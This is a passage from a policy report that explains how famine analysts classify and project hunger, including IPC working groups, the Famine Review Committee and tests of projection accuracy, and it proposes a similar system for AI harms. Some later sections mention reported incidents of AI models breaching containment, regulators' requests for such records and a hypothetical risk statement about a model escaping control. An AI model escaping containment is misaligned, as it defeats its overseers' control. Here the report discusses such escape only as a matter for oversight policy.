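Evidence scores, rates and baselines narrow the plausible phases for a district but rarely leave only one. The IPC therefore has analysts from several organisations debate the classification until they agree. If they conclude that any area is in famine, independent experts check the finding before publication.

### Inside a technical working group

A technical working group includes analysts from government, UN agencies and NGOs, and often academics, all assigned by their employers. The chair is a senior officer, from the government where feasible. The IPC also requires a co-chair from another of its partner organisations, so a ministry is not supposed to run the group alone.

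For each analysis, the group records its participants in a grid. The rows list 11 areas of expertise, from nutrition and markets to climate and conflict, and the columns list five kinds of employer. The grid would show, for example, if every nutritionist worked for the UN. Most of the analysts should have taken the IPC's training and passed its test beforehand. The IPC also wants at least three certified trainers or facilitators in each country, so that groups don't have to rely on help from abroad.

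A facilitator first agrees ground rules with the analysts. Small teams may classify a few districts each and then defend their results to the whole group, a step the IPC calls vetting. Much of the argument is about what an indicator means locally. Michelson, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, give the example of wild foods, which well-fed households eat out of habit in some places but people elsewhere eat only in acute distress. A livestock officer who works in the district probably knows which applies, but a statistician from the capital may not.

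Consensus does not require unanimity. The group decides in advance whether a majority is enough and how it will record minority views. If the facilitator cannot resolve a disagreement, an organisation can reject the result, and the group may pass the dissenting view on to decision-makers. If the disagreement is over Phase 4, the dissenting organisation can ask for an outside review of its alternative analysis.

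The IPC recommends that the group show its results to senior officials before releasing them. The officials can question the findings, and the group may reopen the analysis if the evidence supports doing so. This helps a government to accept the figures, but it also gives officials an opportunity to apply political pressure. FAO's *Final Evaluation of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC)* (2019) found that the national government must usually endorse the results before their release. It also reported concerns in some countries that political compromise affected the results and that the analysts were too junior to resist. In principle, the 2021 manual limits how long a government can delay the results. The group should share them within 15 days. If the official release is late, findings labelled as preliminary should go on the IPC website within 21 days.

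Two quality checks follow the classification. First, the analysts go through the IPC's 13 protocols together, record on a form whether they followed each one, and send it to the IPC's support unit. The IPC's steering committee can make a group that broke the rules remove the IPC logo from its report. An external quality review follows only in certain cases, such as when consensus breaks down over Phase 4 or 5. Officers from the support unit and, where possible, from partner organisations review the worksheets remotely for three to five days. Officers who took part in the analysis cannot review it.

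South Sudan's working group needed this procedure in November 2020, when its members could not agree how many people were in Phase 5 in six counties. They asked for a quality review on 17 November (IPC, 2020). The reviewers noticed that some indicators for Pibor, one of the six counties, had passed the Phase 5 thresholds, and they activated a famine review on 19 November. That review led to a finding of likely famine in four parts of the county. If the group had compromised on a figure instead, outsiders might not have looked at Pibor until later.

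### When the Famine Review Committee steps in

A review is mandatory before anyone publishes a famine classification on the IPC scale, whether the evidence is solid or only reasonable. The rule covers current and projected famines. It also binds FEWS NET. The IPC lists four triggers:

- a working group concludes that at least one area is in famine;
- a group's consensus on a possible famine breaks down;
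- the IPC's support unit is concerned about famine conditions;
- one of the IPC's global partners officially asks for a review.

The last two triggers matter most where a government would prefer not to find a famine, because neither depends on the country's own group.

Experts who took no part in the original analysis first screen it and list the main problems for the committee. The committee then examines the evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths, and judges whether a famine classification is plausible. According to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), the whole process typically takes two to three weeks. The committee's report appears on the IPC website next to the working group's report.

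Four to six specialists in food security, nutrition and related fields lead each review. The IPC's *Call for expressions of interest famine review committee member* says they don't sit on any of the IPC's governing or technical bodies and don't represent their employers during a review. The IPC expects one to six reviews a year, each taking 60–80 hours, and plans to pay the specialists for them.

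The committee can find a proposed famine classification implausible. It can also conclude that a famine is likely when the working group could not agree, as in Pibor, or when the evidence falls short of the usual minimum. Formally, it gives its conclusions to the working group, which can then adjust its analysis. It does not rule on ordinary disputes about Phases 2 and 3. Governments and international agencies, not the committee, decide whether to declare a famine.

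The committee is more independent of the country's analysts than of the IPC itself. The IPC's support unit convenes and chairs the committee and runs its secretariat, and the committee communicates with other IPC bodies only through the IPC's programme manager. The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* dates the committee to 2014 and argues for naming the people who take part in such decisions, so that later researchers can trace who was responsible.

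### Do the groups exaggerate?

Many donors think that IPC working groups inflate their population figures. When Michelson and her colleagues interviewed 21 people who knew the IPC well, including donors, IPC staff and working group members, a common worry was that the groups did this regularly and substantially. One donor pointed out that members have a reason to report more people in crisis, because higher numbers bring money into the country. A former working group member thought the groups generally agreed on the phase but probably overestimated the population. Nobody complained that the groups were too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

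The researchers then tested this on 9,394 area assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering 917 million people in 33 countries (one is actually a border region shared by three countries). The IPC had asked for an evaluation in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. The IPC stood to benefit from a finding that it does not inflate its figures, but the researchers' code is public, as are most of the assessments.

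Their first test looks for clustering around the 20% line, where an area moves from Phase 2 to Phase 3 and officially needs urgent help. Working groups mostly round the share of people in Phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5%, so the highest value an area can have and still be in Phase 2 is 15%. The test has three steps:

1. Count how many assessments fall at each value: 5%, 10%, 15% and so on.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out values near the line. The curve estimates how many assessments there would be at each value if the line made no difference.
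3. Compare the real counts with the curve.

Economists use the same method to find taxpayers who keep their reported income just below a higher tax band. If working groups were raising their estimates for doubtful areas to attract aid, too many assessments would fall at or just above 20%. Michelson and colleagues instead found too many just below 20%.

| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Assessments compared with the smooth curve |
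|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

Only the difference at 20% is small enough to be due to chance. The number of extra assessments at 15% roughly equals the number missing from the three values above it, which suggests that groups moved doubtful areas down. The pattern appears in a range of countries and periods, and it remains when the curve is given a different shape.

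The second test covers the whole range of values. For 1,849 of the assessments, from 15 countries between 2020 and 2022, the researchers had the survey indicators that the groups had used. They took a simple average of the share of people in Phase 3 or worse according to each indicator, and compared it with the group's figure. The averages added up to 293.1 million people and the groups' figures to 226.9 million, which is 66.2 million, or more than a fifth, lower. In 14 of the 15 countries, the groups' figures were below the average more often than above it, and in some areas they were as much as 40 percentage points below.

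These totals come from the smaller sample and count the same people again each time a group assessed their area. They are easy to misread as the number of hungry people in the world. The University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity* gives the totals right after describing the full sample, without mentioning the smaller one.

A third comparison used whichever indicator looked worst in each area, on the principle that anyone short of food by any measure counts as hungry. That gave 488.2 million people, more than double the groups' figure. Michelson and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

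### How far to trust the one in five

No one can observe the true number of people in Phase 3, so each test depends on a stand-in for it. The clustering test needs only the assumption that real hunger doesn't bunch just below 20%, which is hard to dispute. But by the researchers' own rough calculation, the clustering explains only about 4.3 million of the gap of 66.2 million people, or 6.5%.

The rest depends on the average being a fair measure of hunger, and the IPC trains its analysts not to use a simple average. In the Mozambican province of Tete, the local diet made the Food Consumption Score look alarming, and an average would have counted some of that effect as hunger. Michelson and colleagues left out each indicator in turn, and the groups' figures were still lower. This rules out a single indicator that misleads everywhere, but different indicators could still mislead in different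 places, which is the problem local experts are there to solve.

The researchers also found that the groups' classifications fell further below the average when the indicators disagreed more. They read this as caution under uncertainty, but the same pattern would appear if groups were correctly discounting a misleadingly high indicator. Still, some indicators mislead in the other direction. For example, a family that has used up its coping strategies may look better on a coping index than it is. If the groups were only correcting errors, more of the corrections should have gone upwards.

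Expected food aid could also explain low figures. In Afghanistan, the only country with enough data to check, the researchers found at most a weak link between the two. They found no undercounting for Phase 4 or worse, where they think the guidance is clearer.

The manuscript goes too far in claiming that 46% of the areas in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3. The 46% is the excess at a single value, 15%. It implies that about a third of the areas recorded at 15% (46 in every 146) belong in a higher phase, and it gives no reason to move areas recorded at 5 or 10%.

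On balance, the groups seem to undercount, though probably by less than one in five. Neither test found general inflation, which matters more to donors. Some groups may still inflate their figures, since an average over 33 countries can hide the ones that do. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks the groups worry about being accused of exaggeration and so undercount when in doubt. If so, donors' suspicion is helping to make the figures too low.

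### Agreement and its price

The main benefit of consensus is that the people who have to act on a number have already accepted it. Without consensus, a ministry, a UN agency and a charity could each bring their own estimate to a funding meeting and argue over which was right. Users told FAO's evaluators that the collective process was the IPC's greatest added value, and 80% of survey respondents said the acute scale fully or mostly met their needs. As of 2023, donors and agencies used IPC figures to guide about $6 billion of aid a year.

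Secrecy is another drawback, besides caution. The analysts debate in private, so a civil servant can disagree with a minister's preferred figure without the press reporting it. But outsiders can't tell whether a low figure has a good technical reason or a political one. The people interviewed for the undercounting study called the process a "black box", and users in FAO's evaluation wanted to know more about the data and who took part. As a modest remedy, Michelson and colleagues suggest that groups explain any figure that differs widely from the indicators. This would give readers something to check while keeping the debate private.

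The IPC also gives governments a large role. It has tried to embed the groups in national institutions, and FAO's evaluators found this increasingly problematic where the government is a party to the war that is causing the hunger. They also found that people in some countries identified the IPC too closely with FAO, which made it look less neutral. FAO's own evaluation office is unlikely to have exaggerated these problems. The think tank ODI later independently reviewed the IPC in two of the hardest cases, South Sudan (2021) and Somalia, and the Somalia review includes recommendations on how analysts reach consensus.

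Consensus can also cause delay, because members can take time to agree and a government can be slow to endorse the results. FEWS NET avoids most of this delay by classifying on its own, but readers then have to trust one network's judgement. However, if a country's working group objects that FEWS NET broke the protocols in a Phase 4 classification, the case can go to external review. In 2024 the Famine Review Committee examined FEWS NET's April analysis of Gaza, including its treatment of commercial food deliveries, according to the IPC's report.

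FEWS NET is also more fragile than the IPC, as its shutdown in 2025 showed. The IPC has many partners, but few countries could keep up their analyses without foreign donors.

FEWS NET's model may be easier for a new field to start with. The IPC grew out of a single FAO unit in Somalia, and fully establishing a working group in a country can take years. In 2011 that unit and FEWS NET classified the Somali famine themselves, three years before the Famine Review Committee existed. An AI monitoring team could similarly start by publishing its own classifications, with its reasoning open to challenge, and look for partners once people had seen its work.

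### Who might do this for AI

Several official bodies already bring experts together on AI risks. The table compares the four most likely candidates.

| Body | Main job | Members | Access to companies' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Advise on enforcing the AI Act and warn of serious risks from general-purpose models | 60 independent experts | Can ask the European Commission to request it |
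| OECD expert group on AI incidents | Help develop shared definitions and reporting standards | Specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society | What companies volunteer |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess existing research in a yearly report | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | No power to demand it |
| Network of national AI institutes | Develop ways to test and measure advanced AI | Government bodies, from nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Varies, with some institutes testing models by agreement |

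The EU panel has the clearest powers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, it advises on evaluation methods and on which models fall under the strictest rules, among other tasks. Its strongest tool is the *qualified alert*. Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send one to the Commission's AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission can then decide whether to investigate.

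The Famine Review Committee must review a famine classification before anyone can publish it. The EU panel instead chooses when to raise a concern, so it can report a problem that nobody else has noticed, but companies and regulators can call a situation safe without its approval.

The Commission appointed the panel's experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable terms of two years. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and describe what they had changed since.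 The Commission's 25 November account mentions no qualified alert.

In some respects these requests go further than anything available to famine analysts, who can seldom require a government or an army to answer questions. But someone has to check the answers, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission had 36 people in its evaluation unit when it gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August.

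The OECD group's subject is the closest, since it contributed to the definitions of incident and hazard. But its work is about describing events in shared terms, and it would need a new mandate to judge how badly off a population is.

The UN panel has the broadest membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and its first report is due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. It could eventually make a classification acceptable to countries that would distrust one from the EU or the US. But a yearly report is too slow for harms that can change with one product release, and the panel relies on existing studies.

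The national institutes have technical staff, and some have tested models before release, but their attention to incidents is fairly new. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop in May 2026 on managing AI incidents, partly to inform the work of the US government's centre for testing AI. Speakers came from the AI Incident Database, Google, Amazon's cloud business, an association of leading developers and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The workshop was a single event on how to respond to incidents, not a standing group that assesses their severity.

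Governments are also discussing new bodies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international organisation to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which campaigners and researchers want the EU to support. The designers of either body could still give it the job of classifying harm.

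All four existing bodies look more like a Famine Review Committee than a working group. Their members can judge whether someone else's analysis is sound, but they have no national analysis to review, and most don't work for organisations that deal with victims. A working group on voice-cloning fraud, for instance, would need people from the police, banks, the phone regulator, the national statistics office and a charity for older people. Much of this expertise exists in any rich country, but no one has asked those people to meet every quarter and agree on a phase.

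Getting experts to agree is also much harder than bringing them together, and an IPC group has to agree on a phase by the end of its week. In December 2025, a month after an OECD expert workshop on incidents, The Future Society held a closed session for 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from the OECD, national AI institutes and frontier developers. The resulting report, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, lists ideas that gained notable support and says they do not represent a consensus. Participants still disagreed about what counts as an incident, particularly whether slow, widespread effects such as job losses do.

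### Where developers should sit

Developers could be full members of an AI working group, advise it, or only supply it with data. The IPC's example might seem to favour full membership, because its groups include governments that may be to blame for the hunger and agencies that use the figures to raise money. The IPC relies on the mix of members, training and outside reviews to keep them honest.

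Members of a famine group have conflicting interests. An aid agency may gain from a high figure, and an embarrassed government from a low one. Nearly all AI developers would prefer a low figure for their own products, although some might not mind a high one for a rival's. If AI groups turned out to be as cautious as famine groups seem to be, that caution and the developers' interests would both push the figure down.

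The EU separates independent experts from industry representatives. Members of its scientific panel may not work for or have contracts with AI model providers, and must publicly declare any interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Companies can join the Advisory Forum, a much larger body that advises the Commission on the whole AI Act. The forum has five permanent members and 174 others from civil society, academia and industry, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). In November the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views, and its members discussed AI companions as a possible subject for advice. The AI Office obtains information from developers by formal request.

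This seems the better model for classifying harm, but outsiders can easily misread a company's data. If the number of conversations flagged for signs of self-harm doubled in a month, the cause could be a new model that makes users worse or a new detector that catches cases the old one missed. The company's engineers would probably know which. An AI group could therefore question developers in an open session before classifying, and let them correct factual errors in the draft. The developers would leave before the analysts debated the phase. The group would publish every change it made after the companies saw the draft, so readers could judge whether it had corrected a mistake or given in to pressure.

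A strict ban on ties with developers could also exclude people the group needs. Few researchers understand the most capable models, and some of them do paid work for developers. The Famine Review Committee has a looser rule. Its members may have employers with a stake in the subject but don't represent them. An AI group could allow past contracts with developers if members declared them, and have members step aside from any case involving a company that had recently paid them.

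The Future Society's participants noted that developers know how a model behaves, while the firms that build it into their products see its effects on users. Contracts usually prevent each from seeing the other's data. A group that hears only from the developer might never learn what happened in a companion app built on its model. The app's operator should have to supply data on the same terms as the developer, and either company could publish an objection alongside the result, much as a dissenting agency can take its view to decision-makers under the IPC.

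## Projections for named periods

After famine analysts agree on how bad conditions are, they have to agree on how bad conditions will probably be in a few months. Governments and aid agencies need that time to find money and plan. The analysts therefore specify the months a projection covers and give each area a phase, as they do in a current assessment.

### From assumptions to a phase

FEWS NET's method is called *scenario development*, and amounts to a long "if-then" statement. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* lists eight steps, here shortened to six:

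1. Choose the area and the months.
2. Classify present conditions.
3. Write down assumptions about whatever will affect food and income, such as rain, prices, conflict and aid.
4. Work out what these would do to poor households' income and food.
5. Classify the households, and then the area.
6. Name events that have a credible chance of changing the result.

For its Kenya outlook in *Below-average short rains, high temperatures to drive Crisis (IPC Phase 3)* (2025), FEWS NET assumed that the October to December short rains would be poor, temperatures would be 0.5–1.5°C above average, and maize in Nairobi would cost 9–14% more than its five-year average. It expected local fights over grazing land and water between January and mid-March. It also assumed that the government would keep paying cash to about 133,800 households in eight northern and eastern counties.

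The analysts expected herders to find less grass and water, so their animals would give less milk and sell for less. Herds were still small after the drought of 2020–2023. Because maize was expensive, poor families would have to skip meals or sell things they needed to make a living. The analysts concluded that Garissa, Wajir and Tana River counties would be in Phase 3 by January, and Samburu and Isiolo from February.

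This was the *most likely* scenario, but such a scenario can still be improbable. If eight independent assumptions each had an 80% chance of holding, all would hold only 17% of the time. In Kenya most of the assumptions depend on the rain, so they tend to hold or fail together, and one bad rain forecast can make the whole projection wrong.

### Months, aid and revisions

FEWS NET's outlooks cover eight months. For Kenya, FEWS NET (2025) split this period into October to January and February to May. A new outlook starts every four months, so each month gets two projections, the first made five to eight months ahead and the second in the next outlook.

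IPC groups time their assessments to the local seasons. The Kenya Food Security Steering Group, whose members include ministries, UN agencies and FEWS NET, assesses 23 arid and semi-arid counties twice a year, after the long rains of March to May and after the short rains. The projection in its *Impact of 2025 Long Rains on Food and Nutrition Security* (2025) covered four months, and the group's next two projections covered three months each.

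Planned food aid complicates a projection because the aid may never arrive. FEWS NET counts it only if donors will probably fund it and agencies will probably deliver it. Aid is "significant" if at least 25% of households in an area get at least 25% of their calories from it, and FEWS NET marks such areas on its maps with a food bag symbol. An exclamation mark, as in "Phase 2!", means the area would be at least one phase worse without aid.

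Analysts can agree on how much food aid people will receive and still disagree about its effect. In December 2025, FEWS NET's *Historic low October-December rainfall drives widespread Crisis (IPC Phase 3)* (2025) put Kenya's refugee camps in Phase 2! until May. FEWS NET assumed that the most vulnerable households would get 60% of a full ration, the next group 40% and a third group 20%. Two months later, the Kenya Food Security Steering Group's *Impact of 2025 Short Rains on Food and Nutrition Security* (2026) cited the same percentages but put all the camps in Phase 4, using new household data in which more than a third of families had large gaps in their food. The assumption about rations was right, but FEWS NET had apparently overestimated how well families could live on them.

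FEWS NET reports changes every month between outlooks. Its December update lowered the expected harvest from Kenya's short rains from "below average" to "significantly below average" and added three counties to the places where it expected conflict. The projected phase for each area stayed the same. Conditions can get much worse without changing an area's phase.

IPC analysts must list risk factors to watch, and a change in these can trigger an update or a new assessment. An update needs at least four new pieces of evidence from the current season and can only revise a projection that is still valid.

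### Risk of famine

The most likely scenario leaves out disasters that are plausible but less likely. Famine analysts cover these with a separate statement, called a *risk of famine*.

FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) grades the likelihood of a famine scenario from very low to very high. If the likelihood is high or very high, famine is the most likely scenario and FEWS NET projects Phase 5. If it is moderate, FEWS NET announces a risk of famine, and if it is lower, FEWS NET makes no announcement. The statement holds for up to eight months, and analysts reassess it at least every four months.

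FEWS NET warns of famine from drought in the Horn of Africa only when a severe drought has a moderate chance of happening in the months ahead and would probably lead to famine. Drought could always cause famine somewhere in the region, but readers would soon learn to ignore a permanent warning.

The IPC describes a "risk of famine" as a worst case with a realistic chance of happening. It isn't a classification, and analysts are not allowed to attach a population figure to it. According to the World Peace Foundation (2024), the IPC's reviewers found a risk of famine across Gaza in December 2023, projected an actual famine in the north in March 2024, and returned to a risk of famine in June.

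The main weakness of a risk statement is that "moderate" has no percentage attached, which makes the statement almost impossible to prove wrong. If "moderate" meant 10–40%, famine should follow between two and eight of every 20 statements, and researchers could eventually check whether analysts were issuing them too freely.

### What the Kenyan projection missed

In August 2025, the Kenya Food Security Steering Group projected that 2.12 million people would be in Phase 3 or worse from October to January. Early in 2026, it found 3.28 million people in those phases. The table also includes the group's next assessment, from *Impact of 2026 Long Rains on Food and Nutrition Security* (2026).

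| Fieldwork | Assessed in Phase 3 or worse | Projected in Phase 3 or worse |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | 1.76 million (July–September) | 2.12 million (October–January) |
| January–February 2026 | 3.28 million (February–March) | 3.69 million (April–June) |
| July–August 2026 | 2.74 million (August–October) | 2.12 million (November–January) |

The Food Security Portal compares the 3.3 million directly with the 2.12 million, but the two figures cover different months. The projection ended in January, just before the main harvest from the short rains was due, so much of the damage from a failed harvest would have come afterwards. In October FEWS NET had estimated that 3.0 to 3.49 million people would need food aid by May, with the peak between March and May. So part of the 1.15 million gap comes from the difference in months, though it's hard to say how much. Newer population figures account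 for only about 50,000 of it.

The rest seems to come mostly from the rain. The Kenya Food Security Steering Group correctly assumed that it would be below average but didn't specify how far below. By late December most areas had received 30–60% of their usual amount, according to FEWS NET, and the steering group found that Wajir and Mandera had received less than 25%. "Below average" covers everything from a slightly dry season to almost no rain. A figure such as "60–80% of average" would have let readers see when the assumption failed.

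Even a figure can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Kitui's weather station recorded a third more rain than normal, largely because of one storm, but the county lost 95% of its crops.

Several other assumptions also failed:

- **Harvests.** The group expected early crops to bring some relief from late December. Instead, many crops withered or never germinated. On the coast, drought and a caterpillar pest called fall armyworm caused near-total crop failure, and the group's list of assumptions had not mentioned pests.
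- **Livestock prices.** The group expected these to stay above average. They did in most herding counties, but in Mandera, where animals were thin and sick, a goat sold for 29% less than the long-term average.
- **Conflict.** The group expected clashes in four counties between August and October. Fighting also broke out in Narok in December, and herders from other counties clashed with farmers in Kitui.

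The projection was weakest in the counties of Kilifi, Kwale and Baringo. The group had projected no change in Kilifi and Kwale, both on the coast, but then found about three times as many people in need in Kilifi and twice as many in Kwale. It had projected a fall of two-thirds in Baringo, although it also wrote that numbers in such counties would hold steady or rise. The later assessment found slightly more people in need there than before.

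FEWS NET, which had nearly three more months of information, did better on the phases. It expected Phase 3 in eight of the nine counties that the steering group later put there, missing only Kwale. It also expected Phase 3 in Kitui, Makueni and Lamu, where the steering group found exactly 15% of people in need. Michelson and colleagues found too many assessments at this value, just below the threshold, so FEWS NET may have been right about some of these counties too. But FEWS NET took part in the steering group's assessment, so the comparison isn't an independent test.

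The next projection seems to have been too pessimistic. The group expected 3.69 million people to be in need from April to June because forecasts were for average or poor rain in most areas. The rain was average or better in most of the country, and by the summer the number had fallen to 2.74 million. The current projection, for November 2026 to January 2027, depends on forecasts of heavy rain, which could also flood Lamu and push it into Phase 3.

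### What AI has instead of seasons

Rain is a good early indicator of hunger because it comes at known times of year, satellites can measure it, and it takes months to affect what people eat. No indicator of AI harm has all three advantages. The table lists some possible early indicators.

| Indicator | Can outsiders see it coming? | What it might tell analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Releases of models and products | Rarely, because developers choose the date | Whether a harm is about to become easier to cause, or harder |
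| Number of users | Partly, from company figures and surveys | How many people a harm could reach |
| Capability tests | Only once a model is available to testers | What misuse may soon be possible |
| Elections | Yes, often years ahead | When political deepfakes are likely to increase |
| Start dates of laws | Yes | When harm, or only the reporting of it, may change |

Elections are the closest equivalent to the seasons used in famine projections, but they matter for only a few kinds of harm. Periods that begin when a law takes effect can be misleading. If recorded incidents rise after New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, for example, the reason may be that developers have started reporting them.

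The number of users is probably the most useful indicator for everyday harms, because it changes gradually and affects almost all such harms. It can still change fast by the standards of famine work. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of weekly US chatbot users doubled about every eight months in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, an analyst who ignored growth would underestimate harm eight months ahead by half, even if the rate of harm per user stayed the same.

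Analysts could treat capability test scores as a reason to review their assumptions, much as famine analysts use an early rain forecast, but they shouldn't enter the scores directly into a calculation. A better model harms nobody outside the company until someone can use it, and there is no accepted way to convert a benchmark score into a number of victims.

Harm rates can change suddenly, sometimes for the better. Unlike a drought, an AI harm can subside because a company updates its software. In the figures that Mengesha and colleagues used for chatbots and self-harm, the share of bad responses fell from 60% in July 2025 to 8% in October. A projection made in July that assumed no change would have been more than seven times the actual share in October.

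### How far ahead to look

Three months seems a reasonable length for most projections of AI harms, since products and user numbers can change too much over eight months. A shorter period would leave little time to act, and it would be hard to run surveys often enough. Analysts could add a projection for the following three months with wider ranges, similar to FEWS NET's second map.

Reporting delays also limit projections. Self-driving incidents took almost six months on average to reach the databases. If other harms take as long, much of the evidence on one quarter will still be missing from the databases when the next quarter ends. Quarterly projections therefore need faster sources, such as surveys, helplines and company data.

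Some forecasts of AI harm exist, but they look much further ahead. The expert ratings in MIT FutureTech's heatmap, which cover 2025–2030, can help a government set priorities for the decade. But they don't assign the harm to particular months, and for each risk there will be only one outcome to compare with the experts' average. The German official's forecast of job losses gives a number and a country but covers fifteen years. A minister deciding what to do next spring needs something closer to the Kenyan format, despite its errors.

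### An illustrative projection

The projection below continues the example of AI-made sexual images in a country of 10 million adults, where 1,200 people were in Phase 4 or worse and the threshold for Phase 4 was 1,000. All the figures are invented, and no organisation publishes such a projection.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population and harm | 10 million adults; sexual images made with AI without consent |
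| Current assessment | January–March 2027: Phase 4, with 1,200 people in Phase 4 or worse |
| Projection period | April–June 2027 |
| Assumption on use | The number of people using image tools will be 10% higher than in January–March |
| Assumption on harm rate | Harm per user will stay the same |
| Assumption on response | A removal service that already has its budget will open on 1 May and prevent 15% of Phase 4 cases from then on |
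| Projection | Phase 4, with about 1,190 people in Phase 4 or worse (range 900–1,500) |
| Probability | 75% for Phase 4, 20% for a lower phase, 5% for Phase 5 |
| Revise if | A new tool without safeguards passes 50,000 users in the country, helpline calls stay 50% above normal for two weeks, or the service has not opened by 15 May |

In the central estimate, growth in use raises the number of cases from 1,200 to 1,320. The removal service prevents 15% of cases in two of the three months, or 10% over the quarter, which lowers the total to 1,188. The country would be in Phase 4 with or without the service, so the phase gets no exclamation mark.

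The result depends most on the harm rate. If harm per user fell by 16%, the number of people in Phase 4 or worse would drop just below 1,000. The country would also have too few people for Phase 3, so it would be classified as Phase 2. A reader who saw only the phase would think the problem had almost disappeared, so the number and its range have to appear beside the phase.

The probability is an addition to the famine model, since neither FEWS NET nor the steering group put a percentage on its phases for Kenya. At first, 75% would be little more than the group's shared judgement. After a few dozen projections, someone could check whether about three-quarters of those marked 75% had come true. The starting figure of 1,200 is also uncertain, because few surveys are large enough to measure a harm this rare and most of the evidence would have to come from helplines, police and platforms.

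The first revision trigger exists because a new product can spread this harm in days, as xAI's Grok did. A quarterly projection made the week before would have been out of date almost immediately, and a group that waited for its next scheduled meeting would have published its warning after the worst had passed.

### Harms that come suddenly

Projections for named periods suit harms that already affect many people and usually change over weeks or months, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes and dependence on chatbots. Analysts can start from the current level and ask what will raise or lower it. For a rare catastrophe, such as a developer losing control of a powerful model, the current level is usually zero, which gives analysts little to project from.

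Suppose such an event had a 2% chance of happening in any quarter. The most likely scenario would always be that nothing happens, so a projection based on that scenario would be right 98% of the time but would never warn anyone. Analysts would also find it hard to check the 2% figure, because they would expect only one event in about twelve years.

A statement of risk would be more useful. It would describe the bad scenario, the conditions that make it credible now and the date when the statement expires. The possibility that an AI system could escape control some day would not justify a statement, just as the possibility of drought in the Horn of Africa does not justify one about famine. Analysts might issue a statement if a developer reported that a model had breached containment and also planned to give that model wider access within three months. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and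 Anthropic to list such breaches, so some of the evidence may exist, though not in public.

The likelihood would be much harder to judge than for famine. Analysts know from past droughts roughly how failed rains lead to hunger and death, but they have no comparable record of containment breaches leading to disaster. They could still publish a rough range, such as 1–5% over the next three months, with the reasons for it and any dissenting estimates. A range this low would not count as "moderate" under most readings, but it might justify a statement if the catastrophe could affect a whole country.

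## Checking the accuracy of classifications and projections

Researchers check a famine projection by comparing it with the current assessment analysts make of the same area once the projected months arrive. If FEWS NET projected in February that a district would be in Phase 3 from June, they look up the phase FEWS NET gave the district in June. Doing this for hundreds of districts over several years shows how often the projections were right and whether the wrong ones were too high or too low.

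Researchers need to set the rule for pairing analyses before they start, because it is easy to compare the wrong periods. For example, the Food Security Portal describes Kenya's figure for summer 2026 as a 55% increase on the previous analysis, but that is the increase since summer 2025. The figure had fallen by about a sixth since the assessment made early in 2026.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

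In a hypothetical example, analysts make projections for 100 districts, and researchers check only whether each district was in crisis (Phase 3 or worse).

| | Later in crisis | Later not in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Projected in crisis** | 15 | 5 |
| **Not projected in crisis** | 10 | 70 |

- *Accuracy* is the share of all projections that were right, here 85 out of 100, or 85%.
- *Precision* is the share of projected crises that happened, here 15 out of 20, or 75%.
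- *Recall* is the share of actual crises that analysts had projected, here 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- The *direction of error* is the balance between the two kinds of miss. These analysts missed ten crises and projected five that never came, so they leaned towards under-projection.

Low precision means false alarms, and low recall means people went hungry without a warning. A forecaster who never projected a crisis would still have been right in 75 of the 100 districts, but with a recall of zero.

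Most studies of the famine systems use a stricter test than this one, counting a projection as correct only if it matches the exact phase.

### How much better than "no change"?

*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) found that FEWS NET's projections for 25 African countries were right 84% of the time between 2009 and 2020. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) found that the projections for 24 African countries and Yemen were right 78% of the time from 2016 onwards.

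The two studies covered different years and used different units. Backer and Billing divided the map into squares half a degree across (about 55 kilometres), so a large area with a single phase counts many times. Bertetti and colleagues used the areas that FEWS NET classifies and counted each one once, regardless of population. They compared each near-term projection with the current assessment in the next report, about four months later.

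Neither percentage means much by itself, because food insecurity often stays the same from one report to the next. Bertetti and colleagues therefore also scored three simple rules that require no knowledge of rain or prices.

| Forecast | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Same phase as in the last assessment | 76% |
| The worse of the last two assessments | 74% |
| Same phase as a year earlier | 67% |

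The rule that repeats the last assessment is called a *persistence forecast*. A *skill score* shows how much of the gap between persistence and perfection the analysts closed:

*skill = (78 − 76) / (100 − 76) ≈ 0.08*

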